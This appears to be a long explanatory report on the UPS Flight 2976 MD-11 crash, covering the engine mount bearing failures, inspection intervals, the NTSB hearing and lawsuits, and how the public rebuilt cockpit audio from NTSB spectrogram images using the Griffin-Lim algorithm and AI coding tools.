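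UPS required a general and a detailed visual inspection of the aft mount every 72 months. Mechanics had last done both on this aircraft's left mount on 28 October 2021, so the next were due in October 2027. Boeing's letter gave the normal interval as 60 months, which would still have put the next inspection in October 2026, almost a year after the crash. Mechanics had greased the bearing on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the accident, and the laboratory found what looked like grease still inside it.

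### The inspection at 19,900 cycles

A more thorough examination, called a special detailed inspection, was scheduled by flight cycles (one take-off and landing each) rather than months. The original limit for the lugs was 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise it to 29,200 (some accounts give 29,260), and the FAA agreed. This let airlines combine more of their major maintenance and keep aircraft out of service for less time.

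By the time of that request, Boeing had received five reports of broken bearings, though Funk gives the number as seven. The bearings had broken long before the aircraft reached the original limit, as the figures below show for the five reports.

| Flight cycles | What happened, or was due, at that point |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | Replacement of the bearing, under the rules since May 2026 |
| Under 10,000 | Three of the five bearings had broken |
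| Under 15,000 | The other two had broken |
| 19,900 | Special inspection of the lugs, under the original limit |
| 21,043 | Flight 2976 crashed |
| 28,000 | Special inspection of the wing clevis |
| 29,200 | Special inspection of the lugs, under the new limit |

Under the old limit, mechanics would have had to inspect the lugs 1,143 cycles before the crash, which is roughly two years at the aircraft's lifetime average of about 620 cycles a year. They might have found the damage then, but the NTSB has not said when the cracks began, and the lugs could still have looked sound.

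Even the original limit was a poor safeguard for the bearing. If a bearing can break before 10,000 cycles, an inspection at 19,900 may come long after the broken bearing has started to damage the lugs. The 2014 decision looks bad mainly because Boeing asked for a longer interval when it had evidence that the existing one was too long for this part.

### Two days in May

The main dispute at the hearing was how seriously anyone should have taken those reports. Chihoon Shin, the investigator in charge, testified that UPS had reviewed Boeing's letters and decided that it did not need to do anything more, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). NTSB's *2026 UPS Hearing Agenda* (2026) shows that the Board had set aside two and a half hours of the first afternoon for how Boeing and the FAA communicate safety decisions to airlines and how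 UPS evaluates them.

Investigators had found 10 earlier failures of the aft mount bearing in service, three of them since June 2020. The most recent, in December 2022, was on a FedEx aircraft. Aviation Week found that operators had reported seven of the failures to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both, which leaves one reported to neither.

FAA officials testified that four cases over several years would not have been enough to reveal a trend, NTD reported. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason to compile all 10 known cases, which nobody had done. *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) reports that UPS checked the bearings on its 26 other MD-11s after the crash and found irregularities on three. Since one airline found three cases in a single round of inspections, while investigators could trace only 10 from all operators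 over the preceding years, the earlier reports had probably understated the problem.

The second day of the hearing dealt with how Boeing and the FAA had classified the part. Regulators use the term "principal structural element" for a part essential to the aircraft's strength, and such parts get closer attention in design and maintenance. According to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* (2026), Boeing witnesses testified that the lugs had this status but the bearing did not. The distinction makes sense only if a broken bearing leaves the lugs unharmed. Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged at the hearing that they had not realised a failed bearing could lead to broken lugs.

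AVweb's *Guest Post*, an opinion piece on the crash, treats the classification as the root of the failure because it led to weaker inspections of the bearing. That is plausible, and it would explain why Boeing, the FAA and UPS could each treat the same fractures as a minor maintenance problem. But the original mistake does not explain why the classification lasted so long, when reports of broken bearings had been arriving since at least 2008 and any of them could have prompted Boeing or the FAA to reconsider it.

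### UPS, Boeing and the missing requirement

In its July 2026 submission, UPS did not dispute that it had never required the enhanced bearing inspection. It cited Boeing's assurance about safety and its statement that the existing inspections were sufficient. UPS also told the Board that the crash was "inevitable" once the pylon had separated from the aircraft, which would clear the crew of blame for failing to save the plane.

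UPS's main argument depends on the difference between a maintenance manual and a maintenance schedule. The manual explains how to do a job, while the schedule, which here needs federal approval, lists which jobs the airline must do and when. Boeing put the enhanced inspection in the MD-11 manual but, according to UPS, never added it to the schedule. An airline could therefore have the instructions for the inspection without any deadline for performing it.

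Boeing argues that it had warned operators and given them a way to find the fault. It had told them about the fractures in writing, updated the manual and designed a bearing without the groove. In one letter, Boeing wrote that changes to the inspection requirements for the bearing "were warranted" so that mechanics would reliably detect a race that had moved, but it also described the existing intervals and inspection requirements for the aft mount as sufficient. UPS and its maintenance contractor, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, both pointed out this contradiction to the Board.

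Chris Hentz, a vice-president of the contractor, wrote that UPS had asked the contractor's mechanics to check only for corrosion, not for signs of a failed bearing. If so, the mechanics had not been told to look for the fault that Boeing had described.

All these documents come from companies with money and reputations at stake, but their accounts are less contradictory than they first appear. Boeing recommended a better check, and UPS had Boeing's assurance that the fault was not dangerous. The companies disagree about who should have made the recommendation a requirement. Jeff Guzzetti, who has investigated crashes for both the NTSB and the FAA, told the Associated Press that Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company had all contributed. His view seems fair on the evidence so far, but the Board must still decide how much weight each failure deserves.

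### The MD-11 returns without UPS

UPS grounded its MD-11s on 7 November 2025, on Boeing's recommendation. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency order that barred all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs using a method it approved. On 14 November, it extended the order to the DC-10 family because of the similar design.

UPS announced on 27 January 2026 that it had retired its whole MD-11 fleet, at a cost of $137 million, without waiting for an approved repair. The FAA approved Boeing's plan for the aircraft's safe return and lifted the grounding on 11 May, eight days before the hearing. FedEx, which had kept most of its MD-11s, then resumed flights that month.

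Under the plan, operators must replace the spherical bearings every 4,000 cycles, or about every six and a half years for an aircraft that flew as often as the one that crashed. They must do so even if mechanics have not noticed a crack or a displaced ring deep inside the mount. The plan also treats the bearing as a part the aircraft cannot safely lose, which Boeing and the FAA had not done before November.

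### The lawsuits and the final report

Lawyers filed the first lawsuit three days after the crash. Many more followed, mostly from families, injured people and local businesses. The relief officer's widow sued Boeing, General Electric and the maintenance company in February 2026. On 7 May, two law firms filed 15 suits for more than 100 people and several businesses. Those suits also named the captain's estate, which stopped being a defendant in October.

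UPS tried to move at least one wrongful death case to federal court. In July, Judge David Hale sent the case back to Jefferson Circuit Court in Louisville because UPS had not shown that its principal place of business was outside Kentucky, according to WDRB's *Federal judge rules wrongful death lawsuit tied to Louisville UPS crash belongs*. In October, more than 20 lawyers met in court to discuss combining cases.

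The latest dispute is about evidence that the companies gave the NTSB. Boeing and other defendants argued that federal law barred them from giving it to the plaintiffs before the Board finished its work. The NTSB then agreed to the release as long as the documents stayed confidential, and Judge Eric Haner ordered it on 30 November, as reported in Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents in UPS* (2026). The companies must begin within 10 days and finish within 60, by the end of January 2027. They also have 15 days to pass on anything they later give the NTSB.

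One of the plaintiffs' lawyers expects millions of pages of documents, compared with the thousands in the public docket. He particularly wants to see what the companies have told investigators about each other. The public will not see these documents, because a protective order limits them to the parties in the litigation. Separate, stricter rules apply to cockpit recordings in court.

By the start of December 2026, the NTSB had not published its final report or determined a probable cause. At the end of November, Focal News expected the report within the next year, a less precise estimate than the Associated Press had given in July.

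## 19 May 2026: the NTSB publishes an image of the cockpit sound

The NTSB made the image while trying to identify the high-pitched ringing on the recording from Flight 2976. The ringing was strongest at about 6.35 kHz, well above the top note of a piano. It began at 17:13:05.5 and continued at varying strength until the recording ended. A second tone, at about 2.1 kHz, accompanied it.

### An unexplained ringing

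The timing of the ringing helps explain why investigators took an interest in it. If the two recorders' clocks agree, it started more than five seconds before the left engine's readings became unreliable in the NTSB flight data. The ringing might have come from the failing engine mount, the engine itself or something unrelated inside the cockpit.

It was probably not the repeating bell, which investigators had recognised within days and could easily have sounded in another MD-11 for comparison.

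The ringing and the lower tone may have come from the same source. Vibrating objects often produce overtones at whole multiples of their lowest frequency, and 6.35 is almost exactly three times 2.1. But the lower figure is rounded, and two unrelated tones could have that ratio by chance.

Investigators recorded sound on a similar UPS MD-11 to look for a match. Three days after the crash, Inman had said that UPS would supply an aircraft of the same configuration for a comparative inspection, AVweb reported, but he did not mention sound. The UPS MD-11s never returned to service, so the investigators presumably made their recordings on the ground. There they could have run fans, pumps and alarms one at a time and checked each for a tone at the right frequency, but they could not have reproduced the airflow over a wing that had just lost its engine or the noise of a mount breaking up.

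Even after the comparison, investigators identified neither tone in the study. They may return to the question in the final report. At the close of the hearing, the NTSB (2026) hoped to finish that report by May 2027.

### The transcript and the PDF

The PDF that the NTSB published with the transcript on 19 May contained spectrograms of the accident recording and of the tests on the other aircraft. *A PDF Let The Internet Hear The Final Words In The Cockpit* (Skores, 2026) reports that the re-created audio people later posted covered the tests and about the last 30 seconds of the flight. The images must therefore have covered at least that much.

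Thirty seconds is only about 0.4% of the recording. But the ringing lasted from take-off to the end, so an image of all the ringing would also cover everything the crew said during the emergency.

The two files went through different checks. Two directors review the transcript and can cut parts of it. Under the NTSB handbook, the investigator in charge consults the head of the recorder division before deciding to have a sound spectrum study, but a single specialist often carries it out. If the directors cut a remark from the transcript, its sound would still appear in a spectrogram of the same seconds.

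### How a spectrogram is computed

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the air pressure at the microphone at one instant. To find the frequencies in the recording, software cuts the list into short overlapping pieces, called windows, and applies the Fourier transform to each one. The transform finds the steady tones that add up to that piece of sound and gives the magnitude (strength) and phase (position in the cycle) of each tone.

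This procedure is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Hasegawa-Johnson (2023), in *Lecture 6*, a set of slides for a university course on signal processing, writes it as:

Xₜ[k] = Σₙ x[n] · w[n − tD] · e^(−jωₖ(n − tD))

The symbols have these meanings:

- x[n] is sample number n of the sound, and Σₙ means adding up the results for all the samples.
- t is the number of the window, counting from zero, and D is the hop, the number of samples from the start of one window to the start of the next.
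- w is the window function. It equals zero outside a stretch of N samples, so it selects one piece of the sound, and it usually fades the piece in and out at the edges.
- k is the number of the frequency under test, and ωₖ = 2πk/N is that frequency expressed as an angle per sample.
- j is the square root of −1, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Together they let the formula treat a cosine wave and a sine wave as one quantity.
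- Xₜ[k] is the result for window t and frequency k.

In effect, the software multiplies each piece of sound by a test wave of a single frequency and adds up the products. The total is large if the sound contains that frequency; otherwise the products mostly cancel out.

Each result is a complex number, which can be pictured as a point on a flat sheet. The point's distance from the centre is the magnitude, and its direction is the phase. To draw a spectrogram, the software discards the phase, converts the magnitude to decibels with the formula 20 log₁₀ |Xₜ[k]|, and gives each value a colour. Each window becomes one thin column of the picture, with low frequencies at the bottom, and the columns run from left to right in time order.

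### A worked example

Public accounts of the UPS study do not give the settings behind its spectrograms, so the ones here are only illustrative. A 30-second clip with 16,000 samples a second contains 480,000 samples. If each window covers 512 samples and starts 128 samples after the previous one, it lasts 32 milliseconds, and a new window starts every 8 milliseconds. The clip gives about 3,750 windows.

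The transform gives 512 values for each window, but because audio samples are real numbers, the upper half mirrors the lower half and only 257 values are needed. These cover frequencies from 0 to 8,000 hertz in steps of 31.25 hertz. With rows counted from zero at the bottom of the picture, the tone at 2.1 kHz would appear in about row 67 and the ringing at 6.35 kHz in about row 203.

The 3,750 columns and 257 rows hold some 964,000 magnitudes, about twice as many numbers as there were samples in the sound, even though the process discards information. This is because the windows overlap. Each window moves along by only a quarter of its length, so nearly every sample falls into four windows, and the full transform has about four times as many numbers as the recording. Dropping the phases removes half of those numbers.

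Neighbouring columns describe many of the same samples, so their numbers have to be consistent with each other. Software can use this constraint to estimate the missing phases.

### From numbers to pixels

The NTSB did not publish a table of magnitudes. It published pictures in a PDF, and turning numbers into a picture loses more detail.

The width of the image matters most for timing. A plot needs to be 3,750 pixels wide to give each window its own column. At 1,500 pixels, the software has to combine two or three windows in each column, so each pixel covers 20 milliseconds instead of 8. This blurs the sharp start of a consonant such as "t", but a syllable, which typically lasts around a fifth of a second, would still be about 10 pixels wide.

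The analyst also chooses the frequency range. If the plot stops at 4 kHz, it leaves out all sound above that frequency. Voices recovered from such a plot might sound dull, as on an old telephone line, but a listener could still follow them.

Colour limits the precision of each value. With 256 shades spread over 80 decibels, each shade covers about 0.3 decibels, too small a difference to matter much for speech. More is lost at the two ends of the scale, where the quietest sounds all get the same dark colour and the loudest all get the same bright one. Recovering the original values also requires the colour key, or a good guess at it.

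Finally, the file may be compressed. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels and discards fine variation within them. It often also stores colour more coarsely than brightness, which degrades a chart that uses colour to show data. Lossless compression keeps every pixel unchanged. A PDF can hold images compressed either way, sometimes in more detail than a screen shows at normal size.

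Under the same illustrative settings, the count changes like this:

| Stage | Numbers for 30 seconds of sound |
|---|---|
| Original samples | 480,000 |
| Full STFT, with magnitude and phase | about 1,920,000 |
| Magnitudes alone | about 964,000 |
| Image 1,500 pixels wide, with all 257 rows | about 386,000 |

An image of this size has fewer values than the sound had samples, and each value is less exact. Audio rebuilt from it would sound noticeably different from the original, but much of the lost detail is not needed to recognise words.

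### Why the voices were in the picture

The investigators wanted to show two steady tones, but the calculation applies to every sound in the window. A steady tone appears as a thin horizontal line, while a voice appears as a stack of wavering bands, which are the overtones of the speaker's pitch, broken up by patches of noise for consonants such as "s". Some trained readers can work out words from these patterns.

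The plot settings that suit a faint tone also suit speech. To include both tones, a single plot must extend from below 2.1 kHz to above 6.35 kHz, and analysts normally start the axis at or near zero. Such a plot would cover nearly all of the range below about 4 kHz, which carries most of what makes speech intelligible, and some of the higher-frequency hiss of consonants.

The decibel scale has a similar effect. Suppose the ringing had a hundredth of the amplitude of the loudest noise in the cockpit. On a linear scale of 256 shades, it would be only two or three shades above black, and a reader would probably miss it. But it would be 40 decibels below the loudest noise, so on a scale covering 80 decibels it would fall halfway and be easy to see. The decibel scale also brings out the quieter parts of speech.

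Fine timing was less essential. Longer windows, or averaging over a second or more, can often show a steady tone more clearly, though they would blur speech badly. But this ringing varied in strength, and narrow columns help investigators compare such changes with other events in the cockpit. It is unclear how narrow the columns were in the UPS study, but they were narrow enough for other people to recover voices.

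### Earlier sound spectrum studies

Sound spectrum analysis has appeared in NTSB accident reports since the mid-1990s, and an agency spokesperson told Skores that "we've been doing this type of thing for years". The spokesperson said nobody had known that a picture could be turned back into audio.

The NTSB's *Group Chairman's Sound Spectrum Study* (2002) on American Airlines Flight 587 is an early example of how much the choice of settings matters. The plane, an Airbus A300, lost its tail fin and crashed in Belle Harbor, New York, in November 2001. Investigators wanted to know whether the airframe had been vibrating abnormally beforehand. A large airliner naturally vibrates at about 5 to 15 hertz (cycles per second), but the aircraft's tape recorder was designed for sounds from 200 to just over 5,000 hertz.

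The investigators first tried an indirect method. Air rushing past an aircraft makes a steady hiss, and a vibrating airframe should make that hiss rise and fall in time with the vibration. They measured this using only sound above about 2,000 hertz, because voices and other cockpit noises would have contaminated the result. They found a general vibration of 6 to 12 hertz that stayed fairly constant for the rest of the flight.

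They then tried a second method someone had suggested to the Board. They filtered out everything above 100 hertz and made spectrograms of the rest. These showed little energy below about 30 hertz, and loud noises made the method useless for the end of the recording. Neither method revealed any unusual vibration before the rattles and thumps that began the accident sequence.

Those spectrograms went into the docket in a public exhibit, but they are a poor source of speech. A man's voice typically has its lowest component at around 100 hertz, and the overtones that distinguish one vowel from another are much higher. The filter had removed nearly all of those overtones. The investigators had filtered the sound because they needed only the slow vibrations, not to protect privacy.

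The same exhibit also includes a timeline of the final minutes, with the sound waves from three cockpit channels and excerpts from the transcript. At that scale, each column of pixels has to represent hundreds of samples, so a reader can see when a loud sound occurs but cannot recover the words.

The agency's specialists had known for decades that voices leave a recognisable pattern in spectrograms. In 2002, its investigators defined a spectrogram in a footnote and gave "voiceprint" as another name for it. But knowing this is very different from expecting that a stranger could turn a chart in a PDF into listenable audio, so the spokesperson's account may well be accurate.

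The NTSB acknowledged in its notice about the docket system that it had also released sound spectrum images in other investigations. The risk in each file depends on the frequencies, timing and image quality its analyst chose. An image limited to sound below 100 hertz reveals far less than one that extends beyond 6 kHz.

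## 20 and 21 May 2026: the image is turned back into sound

On 20 May, the day after the docket opened, the pilot and YouTuber Scott Manley wrote on X that the NTSB does not release cockpit recordings but had released an image of a spectrogram. He warned that "you can probably reconstruct a lot of audio" from the data in it. Claburn (2026) reprinted the post in The Register, in *Feds unwittingly leak pilots' pre-crash conversation*. By the following afternoon, other people had reconstructed audio from the image.

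### From a post to a clip

In a later video, Manley recalled the post as saying that the NTSB had "accidentally released cockpit audio recordings". The text Claburn reprinted says only that publishing the image was perhaps not a good idea.

Some of Manley's followers took the post as a challenge, according to Michigan Public. Jalopnik's *Crashed UPS Plane's Flight Crew's Final Words Extracted From A PDF* reported that Manley had since deleted the post, but left open whether it had prompted the attempts, because other people might have had the same idea on their own. The timing doesn't settle this, since the image had been public for only a day when Manley posted.

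One of the people who tried was John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines and often uses AI tools to write code. He told Michigan Public that he knew nothing about audio but had turned the spectrograms back into sound in about ten minutes. He did not post the result.

Engadget's *People used AI to recreate the voices of pilots killed* cites an Ars Technica report that a user on X also needed ten minutes, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. That user may have been McElhone, but Engadget does not name the user and Michigan Public does not say which tool McElhone used.

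Others posted their versions on platforms including X and Reddit. At 3:07 p.m. Washington time on 21 May, the NTSB (2026) acknowledged on X that people had made "approximations" of cockpit audio from its images. Manley thanked the agency for looking into it.

### Reading the picture

To turn a spectrogram back into sound, software first has to read the image as a grid of magnitudes. A pixel's position gives its time and frequency, and its colour gives a level in decibels, which the software converts to a magnitude with the formula 10^(dB/20).

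In the last stage, the software adds together the tones described by each column of the grid to produce one short piece of sound. It then places the pieces at the right times and averages them where they overlap. This calculation, called the inverse STFT, returns the original sound exactly if every magnitude and phase is correct.

The image does not contain the phases, which makes it difficult to turn back into sound. On the flat sheet used earlier to picture STFT values, a magnitude of 5 could belong to a point 3 units across from the centre and 4 up, 5 across and none up, or anywhere else on a circle of radius 5. Aalto University's *The Griffin-Lim algorithm*, a page in an online speech-processing textbook, explains that nobody can recover the point from a single magnitude, but software can recover it from many related ones.

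### Why overlap makes the phases recoverable

With the illustrative settings used earlier, each window lasts 32 milliseconds and a new one starts every 8 milliseconds, so each window shares 24 milliseconds of sound with the next.

A steady tone at 1,000 hertz completes exactly 8 cycles in 8 milliseconds, so it is at the same point in its cycle at the start of every window, and its phase stays the same from column to column. A steady tone at 1,010 hertz completes 8.08 cycles in the same time, and the extra 0.08 of a cycle moves its phase forward by 28.8 degrees with each column. The exact frequency of a steady tone therefore determines how much its phase changes from one column to the next.

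The 1,000-hertz and 1,010-hertz tones look different in the picture, even though its rows are 31.25 hertz apart. Both are brightest in row 32, but each also spills into the rows above and below by an amount that depends on its exact frequency. With a Hann window, a common choice that fades each piece smoothly in and out, the 1,000-hertz tone appears in rows 31 and 33 at half its row 32 strength. The 1,010-hertz tone appears in row 33 at 79% of its row 32 strength and in row 31 at only 29%. A tone's frequency can therefore be calculated from the magnitudes, and the change in phase from the frequency.

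Speech is less steady than a test tone, but the overtones of a vowel usually change little in 8 milliseconds, so the same relationship roughly holds.

The shared sound also provides a direct check, because two neighbouring pieces rebuilt with the wrong phases will not match in the 24 milliseconds they have in common. *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval* (2026) uses this check explicitly. Its procedure first recovers each slice of the signal separately, which leaves the slice's overall phase unknown. It then picks a phase for one slice, adjusts the next until the two match where they overlap, and works outwards from there.

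*A Fast Griffin-Lim Algorithm* (Perraudin, Balazs and Søndergaard, 2013) relies on earlier mathematical work, which found that with enough overlap the magnitudes can determine the whole sound apart from one overall phase. For audio, this means only that the waveform might be upside down. Flipping the whole waveform leaves every magnitude unchanged, and a listener would not notice.

### The Griffin-Lim algorithm

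Knowing that the phases are recoverable in principle is different from having a practical way to find them. Daniel Griffin and Jae Lim published one in 1984. Engineers often alter the magnitudes of a recording, for instance to reduce noise, and are then left with phases that no longer fit. The Griffin-Lim algorithm estimates new ones by trial and correction:

1. Give every magnitude a guessed phase, often a random one.
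2. Convert the grid to sound with the inverse STFT.
3. Compute the STFT of that sound, which produces new magnitudes and new phases.
4. Keep the new phases, but replace the new magnitudes with the known ones.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the result stops improving.

Steps 2 and 3 correct the phases. Averaging neighbouring pieces evens out their differences, and the new phases come from the averaged sound. Step 4 then restores the strength that the sound lost when the pieces partly cancelled each other.

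Engineers can measure progress by comparing the magnitudes of the current sound with the known ones. Perraudin and his co-authors use an error that can be written as:

E = √( Σ (|Xₜ[k]| − Sₜ[k])² ) / √( Σ Sₜ[k]² )

Here Sₜ[k] is the known magnitude for window t and frequency k, Xₜ[k] is the STFT of the current sound, and the sums run over the whole grid. An error of zero means the sound has exactly the right spectrogram.

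A simplified case with one tone, one row and two windows shows how the loop works. The windows overlap by three-quarters of their length, do not fade at the edges, and should each have a magnitude of 1. In the initial guess, the second window's phase relative to the first is wrong by 120 degrees.

| Pass | Remaining phase mismatch | Magnitude in the new sound | Error E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 120° | – | – |
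| 1 | 47° | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 12° | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3° | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Three passes almost remove the mismatch. But if the guess is wrong by exactly 180 degrees, the pieces cancel completely where they overlap. Each window then gets its old phase back, and the loop repeats forever with a magnitude of 0.25 and an error of 0.75. In this small example, even a slight change to the phase would be enough to get it unstuck.

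A real recording has thousands of windows and hundreds of rows, and the loop can get stuck more firmly. Two stretches of a vowel may each be internally consistent but out of step with each other. To fix this, the software would have to shift all the phases in one stretch together, and a method that makes small local corrections may never do that. It reaches a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error although a better answer exists elsewhere. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) notes that the algorithm guarantees only a local minimum. Which one it reaches depends on the initial guess.

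Aalto University's page demonstrates the problem with two pure tones. The higher tone completes almost nine cycles in each window, and the algorithm recovers it fairly well. On the lower tone, which completes only about two-thirds of a cycle per window, the algorithm gets stuck on a visibly wrong wave. After 32 passes on a sample of real speech, the overall quality is good, but there is a distortion that is easy to hear.

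Perraudin and colleagues improved on the original by making each step larger. After each pass, their version moves the answer further in the direction it just changed, by nearly the same amount. It usually converged faster in their tests and, when recovering sounds from true spectrograms, reached smaller errors. It recovered a 400-sample bat call perfectly. But the larger steps remove the mathematical guarantee that the process will converge.

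### What "AI" meant in this case

Reports of the episode used "AI" for very different kinds of software. How much of the re-created audio came from the cockpit depends on which kind was used.

In the best-documented use, the user describes the task to an AI coding assistant in ordinary language, and the assistant writes and runs a program, here presumably one using Griffin-Lim or a similar method. McElhone described his own attempt this way, telling Michigan Public that "the AI is just using tools that already exist". He thought somebody could write the code by hand, though it would take much longer. The AI in such a case contributes nothing to the sound itself, because the same program would give the same result if a person had typed it.

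A neural vocoder does contribute to the sound. A vocoder is software that produces audio from a compact description of speech, such as a spectrogram. A neural one is trained on recordings of other speech to learn which waveforms usually go with which spectrograms, and it uses those patterns to fill in what the description leaves out. *Scalable Neural Vocoder from Range-Null Space Decomposition* (2026) says neural vocoders produce more natural and higher-quality speech than older signal-processing vocoders. Griffin-Lim needs no training, and *Structured Spectral Compression based Low-Bitrate Secure Speech Communications for Internet of Things* (2026) uses it for that reason in a system that sends speech over very limited connections. GLA-Grad++ uses Griffin-Lim to guide a neural model.

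Learned detail can be wrong without sounding wrong. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) describes speech systems that receive too little information to identify a speech sound and produce a different one that is plausible and can sound perfectly clean. *PASE* (2025) describes a similar problem in noise-removal software, which can change the words or give the speaker a different voice when the noise is severe. A cockpit recording from the last seconds of a crash is noisy, and an image of it holds less information than the recording, so both problems could arise.

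No account of the UPS clips mentions a neural vocoder. The noise and echoes in the clip CNN described are what one would expect from Griffin-Lim, but a neural vocoder working from a noisy image might also reproduce the noise. The published accounts also don't say whether anybody used AI to clean up a clip before posting it.

Voice cloning would use the least of the original cockpit recording. A cloning system learns a person's voice from a sample and can then read any text in that voice. *Generative Adversarial Network based Voice Conversion* (2025) surveys a related technique, which makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. With either technique, somebody could make a fake cockpit recording from the published transcript without looking at the spectrogram. It would contain the real words with invented timing, tone and background sound.

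Some coverage implied that this had happened. The headline on Godlewski's article in FLYING called the recordings "fabricated with AI", and a picture caption cited the NTSB as saying that people had used AI to "animate the crash transcripts". The article itself correctly described a reconstruction from sound spectrum images. TechCrunch's *AI is being used to resurrect the voices of dead pilots* (2026) reported, citing the NTSB, that people had used the transcript along with the spectrogram. The NTSB's statement of 21 May mentions only the images.

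Someone could still have used a transcript to check or caption a clip without using it to make the sound. Claburn also mentions a separate re-enactment of the accident, made with a flight simulator and the transcript's text. This re-enactment may have added to the confusion.

There is good evidence that at least one clip was not cloned. The clip Skores described included the NTSB's test recordings from another aircraft. These were in the images, but someone faking a cockpit conversation from a transcript would have had no reason to add them.

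### How new the method was

The NTSB attributed the reconstructions to "advances in image recognition and computational methods", and Homendy called the technology "emerging". Claburn replied that it was at least 42 years old, and Jalopnik made the same objection, both citing the 1984 Griffin-Lim algorithm. Perraudin and his co-authors trace the algorithm's core idea to a method that Gerchberg and Saxton published in 1972 for recovering the phase of light waves from pictures.

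Reading a spectrogram means looking up colours in a key, so "image recognition" is a poor description of the method. The term normally refers to software that works out what a picture shows, such as a face or a road sign. An AI assistant might use image recognition to find the chart on a page or read its axis labels, but no one who made a reconstruction has described that as the difficult part.

The phrase "computational methods" is more defensible, although the main advance came long before 2026. For the 30-second example, each pass of Griffin-Lim takes roughly 170 million arithmetic operations, so 100 passes take about 17 billion. At a million operations a second, a good speed for a computer in 1984, that would have taken nearly five hours, while a current laptop needs seconds. An ordinary home computer could already do the job easily in 2009, when the NTSB began putting its dockets online.

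The software was also easy to obtain. Perraudin and colleagues added their version to an existing audio toolbox in 2013, and the main loop on Aalto University's page is four statements of code. Researchers elsewhere in the federal government were studying the subject too. In October 2025, a month before the crash, Voran and Pieper of a Commerce Department laboratory in Colorado published *Frequency-Domain Signal-to-Noise Ratios Illuminate the Effects of the Spectral Consistency Constraint*, a paper on extended Griffin-Lim algorithms.

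By 2026, coding assistants had reduced the skill needed. Before them, a person had to know that phase recovery was possible, find the right method and write a program that worked. McElhone did not know the field and still finished in about ten minutes, if his estimate is right. Engadget and Claburn both accept that AI made the job easier, which is consistent with the algorithm being old.

The NTSB later moved closer to this explanation. In a statement to NPR at the end of May, its spokesman Peter Knudson no longer mentioned image recognition and said that "artificial intelligence may allow" such reconstructions. This is still slightly misleading, because a competent audio programmer could have made one without AI. But nobody is known to have made one from an NTSB docket before May 2026. Someone probably did so then partly because the tools had become easier to use, and partly because Manley's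 post drew attention to this file.

### How close the re-created audio is to the recording

Nobody has published a measured comparison between any of the clips and the original recording. Only people with access to the original could make one. The public evidence is therefore limited to what listeners reported about several clips that may differ in quality.

Skores described background noise and echoes in a clip of the pilots' voices, and Manley heard enough to form a view of how calm they were. The voices were evidently intelligible, at least in part. *From Sound to Occupancy* (2026) reports a test on clean speech recorded close to the microphone, in which a speech recogniser recovered 94.3% of the words after Griffin-Lim, against 94.5% from the original audio. That test used true spectrograms and had none of the noise of a failing aircraft.

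It is harder to recover sound from an image in a PDF than from a true spectrogram, because resizing the chart and rounding its colours change the magnitudes slightly. Almost certainly no sound has exactly the changed magnitudes, so the algorithm can only look for one that comes close. Voran and Pieper, writing about the general problem, found that extended versions of Griffin-Lim can reduce the mismatch but not remove it, and that listeners always hear its effects.

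No algorithm can recover sounds that the chart's frequency range and colour scale leave out. Software also cannot recover how loud the cockpit was in absolute terms unless the chart includes a calibrated scale. A spectrogram of one of the recorder's four channels also omits any sound captured only on the other three.

Phase errors do the most damage to short, sharp sounds. A click contains many frequencies, and it sounds like a click only because their phases line up at a single instant. If the estimated phases are wrong, the click's energy spreads across the window, which is 32 milliseconds long in the example. Consonants such as "p" and "t" become softer, and a thump may gain an echo-like tail. This could explain the echoes in the clip, although the hard surfaces of a cockpit also reflect sound.

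These errors limit how useful the re-created audio is to amateur investigators. It is especially unreliable for clicks and thumps, which the NTSB's transcript group treats with particular caution even when it has the original recording. Steady tones such as the unexplained ringing survive much better, but investigators can measure the ringing directly on the spectrogram.

Qualities of the voice fall somewhere in between. A detailed spectrogram shows how a speaker's pitch rises and falls, how fast the person talks and which words are louder than others, so Manley's impression that the crew sounded calm had some basis in the data. But phase errors can make a voice sound rough or hollow, and a listener might mistake that for strain or miss a real tremor.

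### Hearing what the transcript says

Many people who played the clips could also read the published transcript. This makes their reports of clear speech less reliable, because knowing the words changes how degraded speech sounds.

In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech* (2013), Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues played listeners speech distorted with a vocoder and showed them written text at different times. The text made the speech seem clearer, especially when it appeared before the speech. The benefit declined when the text appeared more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began.

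In *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses*, 21 adults rated the clarity of distorted sentences while researchers recorded their brain activity. They rated a sentence as much clearer after reading the same words, but not after reading a different sentence or neutral text. The brain recordings suggested that expectations had changed how the participants processed the sound, so they were probably not giving higher ratings only because they knew the words.

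For most of the UPS conversation, this effect would have helped listeners hear the right words, because a trained group had prepared the transcript from the actual recording. A listener who read along might have overestimated the clip's quality but would still have understood the pilots correctly.

Wrong text is more dangerous when the audio is unclear. Fraser (2018), in *Assisting listeners to hear words that aren't there*, used an indistinct recording of the kind police make in secret to show how easily a transcript could persuade people that they were hearing words she had made up. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, found that listeners' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had heard correctly. They were writing about lawyers and judges, who have far more reason to be careful than somebody playing a clip on X.

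Errors were therefore most likely in passages that the published transcript left out or marked as uncertain. If someone captioned a clip with a guess, later listeners could easily have heard the guessed words. A fair test would be to play the audio to people who had not seen the transcript or any captions and ask them to write down what they heard. No one appears to have done this with the UPS clips.

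## 21 May 2026 onwards: the NTSB closes its docket and reviews its files

On the afternoon of 21 May, about 55 hours after the docket for UPS Flight 2976 opened, the NTSB announced that its whole docket system was unavailable. The agency reopened most of the system the next day. The dockets for a few dozen investigations stayed closed, and the NTSB does not appear to have said what happened to them.

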